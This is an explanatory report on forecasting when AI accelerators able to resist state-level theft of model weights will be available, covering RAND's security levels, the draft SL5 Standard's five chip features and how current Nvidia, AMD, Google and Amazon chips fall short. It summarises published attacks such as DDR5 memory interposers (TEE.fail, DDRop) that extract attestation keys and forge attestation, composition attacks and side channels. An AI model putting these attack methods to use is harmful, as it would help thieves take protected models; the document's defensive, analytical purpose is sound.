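# Forecasting when AI accelerators able to resist state attackers will be available

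## Why protecting a model from a state can depend on the chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells to data centers. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. These chips mostly multiply inputs by a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions.

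Copying a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

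A government that wants a rival's best model can try things that few criminals can, such as placing an employee, tampering with a hardware shipment or getting a technician into the building. Developers can defend against much of this with guards, locks and careful software. The chip is harder to protect because it has to hold the weights in readable form while the model runs. An attacker who reaches the chip faces only the defenses the manufacturer built into it, perhaps years earlier. So it matters when accelerators able to withstand a state will go on sale, and how long they will then take to fill the data centers.

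### The path of the weights

A trained model is stored as a set of files. The developer encrypts them, puts them in cloud storage and leaves the key with a key management service, a separate system that stores keys and controls their use. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design guide for this arrangement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The two companies consider the encrypted files safe enough in ordinary cloud storage but worry more about the key. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account at the cloud provider could change one access rule and have the service decrypt all the files.

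To run the model, the developer sends the encrypted files over the data center's network to a host computer, a server with a conventional processor (CPU) and often several accelerators. In an ordinary deployment, the host decrypts the files and copies the weights into the accelerators' own memory over a connection called PCIe. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this memory as a stable, read-only store that the host fills once at start-up and the chip reads on every pass through the model, for as long as the service runs.

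A model's weights normally have to be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. Methods of computing on encrypted values exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference (running a trained model). OpenAI has proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. After that point, the chip has to protect them.

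### Protecting data while a chip uses it

Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep data safe during processing, even from the machine's operator. The processing happens in an isolated part of the processor called the trusted execution environment, or enclave. On a CPU, the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that neither the operating system nor the cloud company ever holds. An administrator who copies the server's entire memory gets the enclave's data only in encrypted form.

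The enclave still needs the key to the weights, which it gets through attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. In the exchange Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave, signs it and sends it to the key service with a temporary public key. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key, so that only this enclave can decrypt it. If an attacker had altered the program to save a copy of the weights to disk, the fingerprint would not match and the service would refuse the request.

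All of this depends on the key that signs the statement. On Nvidia's H100, the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, the signature traces back to an identity key that Nvidia burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one security processor on the chip can read this key. The key and the small circuit that guards it are called a root of trust because the chip's other security checks depend on them. Someone who extracted the key could forge statements that appear to come from a genuine H100 and use them to request the key to the weights. Nvidia keeps most of the design secret, so Gu and colleagues had to piece much of it together from patents and from the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. A customer who wants to check the root of trust would face the same obstacle.

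In the H100's confidential mode, the CPU's enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them to send them over PCIe, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another design, in which the accelerator obtains the key itself and the host only forwards data it cannot read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither the contents of its memory nor the links between GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

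It is less clear whether Blackwell also encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does, but at that time no cloud provider offered the chip in confidential mode for testing. Jain and colleagues, writing later, state that both generations hold the weights in memory unencrypted, behind access controls, because encrypting every read would slow the chip too much. The Blackwell benchmark paper calls the links "encrypted" but the GPU memory only "protected", which fits Jain and colleagues' account better but doesn't settle the question. Either way, the weights are unencrypted when the chip computes with them.

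| Where the weights are | Ordinary service | Nvidia's confidential mode | Who could read them if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Encrypted | Encrypted | Anyone able to get the key from the key service |
| Host memory | Readable | Encrypted | The cloud operator, or an intruder in control of the host |
| Host-to-accelerator link | Readable | Encrypted | Someone in the building who taps the link |
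| Links between accelerators | Readable | Unprotected on the H100 unless traffic goes through the host; encrypted on Blackwell | Another customer's accelerator on the same network |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Closed to outside software; sources conflict on encryption in Blackwell | Another machine with a path to the memory, or someone who probes the hardware |

Most models belong in the "ordinary service" column. Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20%, and that this is why most inference runs without it.

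Two kinds of attack get around encryption and access control. One uses a side channel, an unintended leak of information through power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. In an old example from RAND's report, the CIA studied what an Egyptian cipher machine gave off as it worked, then picked it up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. A GPU's built-in performance counters could leak information in a similar way, so NVIDIA switches them off in the H100's confidential mode. Many experts doubt that anyone could extract a whole model this way, because side channels are slow and the weights can run to terabytes. But a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, and a thief who already has the encrypted files needs only the key to decrypt them.

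The other is to open the hardware. Tamper protection means physical measures that resist, reveal or respond to this, such as a card-payment terminal erasing its keys when someone forces the case. Nvidia's confidential computing assumes an attacker who may control the host, listen in on the PCIe link or pull the GPU out of the server. It does not cover one who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside. Gu and colleagues explain that dense modern packaging makes this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. It is reasonable to assume that a dishonest cloud technician won't do this, but the assumption is weaker for a state, which can buy the same model of chip and destroy as many as it needs to while learning how.

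### RAND's attackers and security levels

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* tried to rate how much a defender should expect an attacker to be able to do. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six more were prominent in the security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The researchers then listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked the experts to score how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). They revised the scores over several rounds and at in-person workshops.

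The five attacker classes, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), each have a matching security level (SL1 to SL5).

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited skills | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker | SL2 |
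| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation | SL5 |

The budget is per operation. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a government that mounts an OC5 attack has chosen that target over nearly all others.

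RAND generally placed a countermeasure in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the attack it addresses, then adjusted the lists with the experts. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary practice, such as multifactor authentication, prompt software updates and outside reviews. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights, since the attacker may be an employee. RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but it defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

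The experts' scores were similar for OC1 to OC3 but varied much more for OC4 and OC5. Side-channel attacks were among the most disputed, and the experts also disagreed about what SL5 would require. Several with national security backgrounds said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The upper end of the scale therefore rests on the judgment of people who cannot share all their evidence. RAND has nevertheless kept the scale, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five classes with the same budgets and staff numbers.

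### What RAND asked of hardware in 2024

At SL4, the accelerator itself becomes a security problem. RAND no longer trusted software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most. It called for keeping the weights in a physically separate setup, with hardware that limits the total data leaving it each year to a small fraction of the weights' size (its example was 5%). It also called for source code audits of all hardware in use, and named GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap.

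SL4 also called for confidential computing, "when available", and set three conditions:

- The enclave has protection against physical attack.
- The key to the weights originates inside the enclave and never leaves it.
- The enclave runs only signed code, fixed in advance and audited, that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

RAND added that confidential computing on GPUs did not then meet the first condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the second condition in effect puts the key service inside the enclave, which is hard to build where the enclave has no permanent storage. So the shortage of suitable chips began at SL4, one level below SL5, and the words "when available" seem intended to let a developer reach SL4 without them. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step and feasible in the near term, but in mid-2024 RAND still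 called it nascent and not ready for production.

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. One of the two ways it offered to hold the weights is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any route. That can work for training and much research, but not for a product, which needs many copies of the model on many accelerators and a connection to its users. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer who keeps a model isolated can rely on the building and the guards, but selling access to it while staying safe from an OC5 attacker requires better security from the hardware.

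For that case, RAND recommended developing devices like hardware security modules for machine learning. A hardware security module is a hardened device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. RAND drew a comparison with the private keys of the authorities that issue the internet's security certificates. The machine-learning version would hold the model's weights along with their key. It would run the model and allow a limited amount of further training, but would have no function for outputting the weights. Circuits would enforce these limits, so a flaw in signed software could not remove them. The device would have a tamperproof enclosure.

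RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. It left open how the devices would share weights and keep them synchronized during training, and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers. Yet it said it had excluded from SL5 anything that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, which would mean that building the device takes only engineering and money. Given the open questions, this seems somewhat optimistic, at least for an accelerator that has to be as fast as ordinary ones.

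SL5 also required formal verification of hardware components critical to the weights' security. This is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. To counter side channels, RAND called for random noise and delays on outside connections, and for computing times that do not vary with the values of the weights. Developers would have to build their own hardware or get it from suppliers vetted on an ongoing basis by a highly reliable body, such as the national security community. Read strictly, this means that a developer could not choose the newest accelerator for its speed alone.

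RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further on the data center around the chip, with a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that have one-way data links and formally verified protocols between their separate parts. The "SL5 Standard for AI Security" (Thiergart et al., May 2026) sets five hardware requirements for the accelerator itself.

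## Defining what would count as available

Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast "State-proof AI chips will be available by 2030" came true. Suppose a manufacturer announces such a chip in 2028 and ships it in 2029, a laboratory finishes testing it in 2030, and by 2032 it does most of the computing in large data centers. "Available" could refer to any of those dates. "State-proof" is harder to define, because nobody can observe whether a chip would resist a state that has not yet attacked it. A forecaster has to define both terms for a probability to be meaningful.

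### What the chip has to do

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the hardware more precisely than RAND did. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies. In its design, the most sensitive models run in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Accelerators in these enclaves need five features, and current commercial accelerators lack at least one of them.

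An integrated root of trust protects against impersonation. An intruder who controls the host could run a program that poses as an accelerator and requests the weights, but the program could not produce a valid attestation without the chip's identity key, which the host cannot read. Accelerators also have to verify each other's attestations before they exchange data, without relying on the host to confirm either one's identity.

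Memory isolation is meant to stop an intruder from using the host to read the accelerator's memory directly. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator itself to control which parts of its memory the host can reach, so that even an administrator with full rights over the host cannot change this. The accelerator must also block the host's access before decrypting incoming data, and finish encrypting its results before restoring it.

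Large models run on many accelerators at once, and someone in the building could tap the connections between them. Encrypting those connections makes intercepted data unreadable and reveals attempts to alter it.

Tamper protection defends against an attacker who has physical possession of the chip. It has to cover the compute cores and memory as well as the key storage, because the cores work on unencrypted data. It also has to begin at the factory, because someone who alters the chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other defense.

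The last feature is verification that only authorized code runs. An attacker who can run their own program on the accelerator can copy out the weights without breaking into the chip. The chip therefore has to check a signature on its firmware and on all code that runs afterwards. These checks don't prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which a hostile host combines approved operations, each harmless alone, in a way that leaks data. The firmware could enforce an approved sequence, or engineers could merge the operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole. It is still unclear whether either method is practical for training or for research on a model's inner workings.

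A judge could check much of this from documents and simple tests, but not tamper protection, because Thiergart and colleagues set no minimum strength for it and leave the choice of mechanism to each organization's own risk assessment. For its hardened device, RAND specified Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, but that standard has only four levels. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for security hardware on AI accelerators, lists a tamper-evident enclosure among its future projects. An enclosure that only shows that someone has opened it may be enough for an inspector, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking the weights. A forecast therefore has to set its own threshold. A reasonable one is that opening the package makes the chip erase its keys and any weights it holds before the attacker can read them.

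A forecast should also name the version of the standard it relies on. The current version, 0.1, is a draft and is expected to be refined significantly.

### A chip is only part of SL5

SL5 describes a whole system rather than a chip, and only nine of the standard's 43 controls specify features of the accelerator. Most of the others concern the network, the building, the staff and the suppliers. They include a physical cap on how much data can leave a weight enclave, shielded racks, and a rule that nobody may be alone in the secure area.

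RAND warns that extra strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Its experts estimated that an OC5 attacker would have more than an 80% chance of success against a technology company with ordinary protections using any of five methods that work through people, including bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired. They gave the same estimate for finding a less secure copy of sensitive data. An SL5 site would be a much harder target than that company, but the chip would contribute little to the difference. An attacker who can steal a second copy of the weights from a poorly protected server does not need to defeat the accelerator's defenses.

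The standard also covers research that could help a rival build a similar model. RAND points out in its report on algorithmic insights that such knowledge can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

"Qualifying accelerator" is therefore a clearer term, meaning one that meets all five hardware requirements. Someone can check whether a chip has the required features, but whether a state could still steal the model depends on the whole site.

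### Five milestones

A qualifying accelerator will pass through several stages before it is used, and the press could report any of them as the arrival of secure AI chips. The criteria below are proposals, and other thresholds would work as long as the forecaster fixes them in advance.

| Milestone | It has happened when | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Design announced | The manufacturer publishes a document that names a product, commits to all five features and covers attackers who open the package | A roadmap slide; a promise of "confidential computing" in general |
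| First shipment | An outside customer has production units with all five features working, or a company that makes chips for itself runs its regular work on them | Engineering samples; features that await a firmware update |
| Independent testing passed | An outside laboratory or government agency states publicly that it spent at least a year and $10 million attacking production units, with the full design in hand, and could not extract the weights or the identity key | The manufacturer's own tests; a certificate for the security processor alone |
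| First secured site in operation | A developer runs one of its most capable models on qualifying accelerators, and an outside assessor confirms that the site meets a named version of the SL5 Standard | Self-certification; a pilot; a secured site with ordinary accelerators |
| Most of the fleet replaced | Qualifying accelerators provide more than half the computing power of a named list of developers, according to a source chosen in advance | More than half of one year's sales; more than half of all chips by number |

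An announcement is weak evidence that a qualifying product will ship. Security features have to be in the design before tape-out, when the manufacturer sends it to the factory, and until then the manufacturer can drop any that slow the chip too much or delay the launch. The shipment criterion has a separate clause for companies that make their own chips because Google, for example, could fill its data centers with qualifying TPUs without selling any.

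The testing criterion needs the most detail because there is no accepted pass mark. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no security standard specifically for AI data centers. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, analyzes threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations, but these are not criteria a chip can pass or fail. Thiergart and colleagues ask buyers to examine a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, checking that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip could pass all these checks even if a laboratory with the right microscope could extract its keys.

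The standard lets the developer's own chief security officer accredit the secured site, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The criterion here therefore requires accreditation by someone outside the developer. It also requires the site to use qualifying accelerators, because the building could well come first. In August 2026 RAND said that SL5 inference sites can be built now with proven technologies, if their users accept limited connectivity and fixed software. An accurate headline about the first SL5 data center could therefore provide no evidence about whether qualifying accelerators are available.

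Fleet replacement is measured by computing power because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. This milestone is more demanding than security requires, since the five features are mandatory only inside weight enclaves. A developer could move its best model onto qualifying accelerators long before they made up half its fleet.

For a developer deciding what to buy, "available" is most useful if it means that a qualifying accelerator is on sale and has passed independent testing. Forecasting only the announcement is less useful, because the announcement could come years earlier without making any model safer.

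### Evidence about an attack nobody can stage

The $10 million in the testing criterion is the budget RAND assigns to an OC4 operation and 1% of the budget it assigns to OC5. No laboratory can hire 1,000 people for several years to reproduce an OC5 attack, and it could not buy techniques that only a few intelligence agencies know. A state that could run the full test would have little reason to publish the result. Any claim that a chip resists OC5 therefore rests on indirect evidence.

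The best evidence comes from well-equipped testers who start with access that a real attacker would have to gain. RAND recommends giving outside testers the design, the code and an employee's credentials, testing each layer of defense separately, and counting the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system. A state might need years to gain the access these testers have on their first day, which partly offsets its larger budget. But testers can only try methods they know about, and RAND expects the strongest attackers to have others. A pass therefore shows that the chip withstands the best publicly known attacks, which is a weaker result than withstanding an OC5 attacker.

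Formal verification has a different weakness, which is that a proof covers only what the specification includes. A circuit can follow its design exactly and still leak a key through its power use. The factory may also have built something other than the verified design.

RAND also asks for independent security layers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had an even chance of breaking each layer, independently of the others, all four layers would fail about 6% of the time and all eight about 0.4%. The five chip features are not independent, so a manufacturer that counts them as separate layers overstates its protection. Thiergart and colleagues explain that firmware implements the other protections, so an attacker who can change it can switch off memory isolation, attestation and the encrypted data paths together.

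Two other kinds of evidence deserve much less weight: a clean record and an estimate of what an attack would cost. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, so a chip with no known thefts after two years on the market may be secure or may have had thefts that nobody has detected. Cost estimates usually include developing the tools, but a state may already have them and can reuse them, so a chip that costs $50 million to break the first time could be cheap to break the tenth time.

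An endorsement from a national security agency would be more informative, because the agency may know about attacks that the public does not. But outsiders could not check its reasoning, and an agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret for its own use.

A successful attack is stronger evidence about a chip's security than a failed one. If researchers publish a way to extract the weights or the identity key from production units, and the manufacturer cannot fix it without new silicon, the chip does not resist OC5, even if it is certified. The testing criterion should therefore cancel a chip's pass if such a result is published before the forecast's deadline.

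### How the experts' disagreement changes the question

RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about whether the levels would work at all. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to secure a model against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

If the SL3 measures are enough, it hardly matters when the chip becomes available, because SL3 does not call for confidential computing, let alone tamper protection. We would then need to forecast when developers will finish restricting access to the weights, watching for insider threats and hardening their software, all of which they can do with the accelerators they already have.

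If nothing can hinder OC5, a forecast should put the probability of chips that resist it near zero for every year. Accelerators that qualify could still be useful against OC4, which RAND expects leading states to attempt far more often, but forecasters would have to state that the protection is against OC4 and not OC5. Readers would also have to plan for the theft of any model that a leading state wants badly enough.

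The date matters most to people with views in between, who think that strong measures can work and that the chip is one of the measures a site cannot easily do without. The experts also disagreed about which measures are most important, though they found it easier to agree on a list. Some considered a cap on the data leaving the system extremely useful, and others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Someone who trusts the cap will worry less about a compromised chip, because an attacker would still have to get terabytes of stolen weights out of the building.

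A forecaster can separate these disputes from the engineering by giving one probability that a qualifying accelerator ships by a certain date and another that a well-run site using it would stop most OC5 operations. If two forecasters both put the first at 60%, but one puts the second at 50% and the other at 5%, their forecasts of a site that can resist a state by that date are 30% and 3%, even though they agree about the chip industry. News from manufacturers should change the first estimate, but very little public information is likely to settle the second.

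## Measuring how far present accelerators fall short

No accelerator on sale or announced in late 2026 is known to have all five features of a qualifying accelerator. Nvidia's chips come closest, and the newer generations encrypt more of the links between chips. But Nvidia's published threat model for Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell does not cover an attacker who opens the package.

| Accelerator | Root of trust | Memory isolation | Link encryption | Tamper protection | Code verification |
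|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Met | Partly met | Absent | Absent | Partly met |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Absent | Partly met |
| Nvidia Rubin | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| AMD Instinct | Undisclosed | Absent | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Google TPU (seventh generation) | Partly met | Absent | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partly met |
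| Amazon Trainium | Undisclosed | Absent | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

"Absent" means the vendor excludes the feature or a source reports that the chip lacks it. "Undisclosed" means the published descriptions do not establish whether the chip has the feature, though a large customer may know more under a confidentiality agreement. The root-of-trust column covers the identity key, its storage and attestation. The link-encryption column includes authentication between accelerators.

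The evidence is best for Hopper, because outside researchers have tested the H100. The Blackwell marks rely more on Nvidia's own documents, and the Rubin marks rely more on its announcements. The other three rows come mostly from a secondary survey written around the start of 2026, so forecasters should recheck them before using them.

### What Nvidia's chips do

Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, as it did with Hopper. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never have access to the key. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes hardware-rooted attestation for Rubin as well.

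Link encryption has improved the most. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that Hopper leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts them for up to eight GPUs. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

A rack of that size can hold a very large model for inference, but large training runs span many racks, and these descriptions do not cover traffic that leaves the rack. They also do not specify whether the GPUs check each other's identity without relying on a CPU. Rubin's rating is therefore "partly met".

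Confidential mode now causes a smaller slowdown than the 10 to 20% delay that Jain and colleagues gave as the reason most operators leave it off. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion weights on its B300, a later Blackwell chip, and found that confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5% after engineers had adapted the inference software to it. If operators see similar figures in ordinary service, speed will be a weaker reason to leave the mode off.

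There is independent evidence for memory isolation. Acting as a hostile host, Gu and colleagues used about 4.2 million reads to try to access all of an H100's control registers, through which software manages the chip. Turning on confidential mode reduced the share of reads that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 reads), and the host could no longer reach the protected part of the GPU's memory. Nvidia has not published what the still-readable registers do.

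The same tests found smaller leaks. The H100 encrypts the contents of commands exchanged with its driver, but leaves most of their labels and pointers readable. A hostile host could follow the commands and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones, which reveals roughly how much data is moving. None of these leaks lets the host read the weights, but Gu and colleagues could not assess the data path used by CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because important parts of its software are closed-source.

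### Blackwell's dependence on the host processor

In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues object mainly that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment, when the accelerator should enforce both itself.

In Nvidia's design, the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a protected environment on the host's CPU. The driver inside it sets up encryption keys with the GPU, configures it and sends it programs to run. The GPU checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. It can also check that certain commands came from the right virtual machine, but the virtual machine determines which programs to send. This lets customers run their existing code unchanged, but it is also why code verification is only "partly met".

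The virtual machine also holds the model's weights before passing them to the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine by defeating Intel's or AMD's protections can take the weights without attacking Nvidia's chip.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root signing secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, AMD's current form of confidential computing. AMD had tied the signing keys to the firmware version so that a machine running old, vulnerable firmware could not pass as an updated one. The result covers one older generation, but a GPU that relies on such a CPU is also exposed to the flaw.

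Thiergart and colleagues want only the accelerator to be able to decrypt the model's weights. A compromised CPU could then stop the work but not read the weights.

### Permitted operations that leak in combination

Excluding the CPU does not fully solve the problem, because the host still sends the accelerator its instructions. An attacker who controls the host could mount a composition attack by calling approved operations, such as copying numbers and returning a finished answer, in an order that puts part of the weights into the output. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

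Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Dhar and colleagues for neural processing units, another kind of accelerator, is one proposed answer to both the dependence on the CPU and composition attacks. It does not require trusting the CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence, so the check fails if the host changes the order. A buyer cannot add this design to a finished product because it needs the vendor's firmware and suitable hardware.

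The alternative is to merge several kernels, the small programs that run on the accelerator, into one fused kernel. If a whole stage of the computation runs as a single kernel, the host has fewer pieces to rearrange. Engineers must then verify that no kernel on the approved list leaks data, either alone or in combination with the others. A developer could do this without the vendor's cooperation, but the software would be more complicated. The guarantee also holds only if the chip blocks every kernel that isn't on the list, and on Blackwell this still depends on the CPU.

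Both approaches suit inference best, because a model repeats nearly the same sequence of operations for every token. Training code changes more often. Research on a model's inner workings may be the hardest case, since researchers want to read out intermediate values and a check against leaks has to restrict access to them.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

Nvidia appears to be the only vendor whose accelerators have their own confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1's survey of public documentation. AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine through an encrypted and authenticated connection to an AMD CPU, but the GPU has no enclave of its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this kind of connection as a fallback and warn that side channels may defeat it. AMD has also announced a rack called Helios, but VentureBeat's comparison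 with Nvidia's Rubin emphasizes Helios's open connection standards and gives no details of its security features.

Google's security features have moved closer to the accelerator. For the TPU v5p, dotmagazine (2026) describes a separate security chip, Titan, as the root of trust for the whole server. The seventh-generation TPU has an integrated root of trust and checks its firmware at start-up, so it gets two "partly met" marks. But a Google representative told elsiejang1 at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that more demand might get it onto the roadmap. In May 2024, Google DeepMind had listed TPUs with confidential computing under the highest security level of its safety framework.

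Amazon protects Trainium mostly with systems outside the chip. Its Nitro system isolates customers from each other and can confirm that approved software is running before anyone decrypts the weights. The survey found no equivalent on Trainium of Nvidia's on-chip protection.

These differences matter because developers use accelerators from several vendors. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. A qualifying Nvidia product would help such a developer only if the developer kept its most sensitive models off all other accelerators.

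### Physical attacks on the host's memory

Thiergart and colleagues also state that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is slightly too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks and count "basic" ones as covered, including devices that listen in on PCIe or the host's memory. But Nvidia leaves the protection of host memory to the CPU vendors, and both Intel and AMD exclude such attacks.

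Researchers have exploited this gap repeatedly. A server's main memory sits in removable modules, and someone with access to the machine can fit a small device called an interposer between a module and its slot. In 2025, the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks used interposers against servers with older DDR4 memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University then extended WireTap to current DDR5 servers in an attack called TEE.fail (Intel, 2025).

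The TEE.fail attack used less than $1,000 of equipment, available second-hand. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that counted as fully up to date. With those keys, they ran a GPU workload outside the enclave and still passed attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing. This attestation combines a statement from the GPU with one from the CPU, so forging the CPU statement was enough to defeat the check without compromising the GPU's own key.

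*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way server CPUs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can compare encrypted results. Fixing this would require changing the encryption circuits inside the CPU.

A newer attack exploits the fact that the CPU can check whether memory is encrypted but not whether it is current. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a low-cost board that makes a server accept old data as new. The researchers used it to interfere with confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, and to forge attestation reports on Intel. The attacker must also control the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky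 equipment and slowed the memory, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside its threat model, and Intel kept to the same position. De Meulemeester and colleagues coordinated their disclosure with both companies. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, notes that AMD has begun to narrow this exclusion, so later processors may resist these attacks better.

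### What a $1,000 attack implies about a state

The equipment for TEE.fail is within the budget of RAND's OC1, the hobbyist. University specialists invented the attack, so the equipment cost understates its difficulty, but anyone repeating a published attack avoids most of that work. An OC5 operation has a million times the money and starts with techniques that are not publicly known. A forecaster should assume that such an attacker can defeat the memory protection of these CPUs whenever it has physical access to the machine.

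Getting physical access to the machine is the harder part. As *TEE Anchor* points out, someone has to install the interposer, so a tightly guarded data center resists these attacks better. But guards are less likely to notice an installation that takes only minutes, and a state might bribe a technician or install the device before delivery. The SL5 Standard addresses the risk of a bribed technician with a rule that nobody may be alone in the secure area.

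An attacker with a stolen attestation key may not need to get past the guards. The attacker could buy a server, extract its key at leisure and use it to impersonate a genuine machine. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine Intel server, it might send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. A service that accepts only listed machines would reject the request. The isolated networks in the SL5 design also help, because an outside machine cannot reach the key service.

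The exclusion of physical attacks matters most when the customer owns the hardware. NVIDIA has published a reference design in which AI developers send encrypted models to a customer's own data center and rely on confidential computing to keep the customer from reading the weights. If the customer is the thief, or a government can compel the customer to cooperate, the attacker controls the building's physical security.

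The interposer attacks reveal much less about the accelerator. Its memory sits inside the chip's package, which has no slot for an interposer, and none of these attacks opened the package. The lack of such attacks is only weak evidence that the package is secure, because few academic laboratories can afford to ruin expensive accelerators.

Side channels offer another way to steal a model, but the results so far are weaker. *Kraken* (2026) includes a proof of concept for detecting, at a distance, electromagnetic leakage from a language model running on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. Detecting leakage falls far short of recovering a large model. However, an attacker may not need the whole model if the developer adapted a public one by changing a small share of its weights, because only those weights are secret. This shortcut does not work against a frontier model whose weights are all private.

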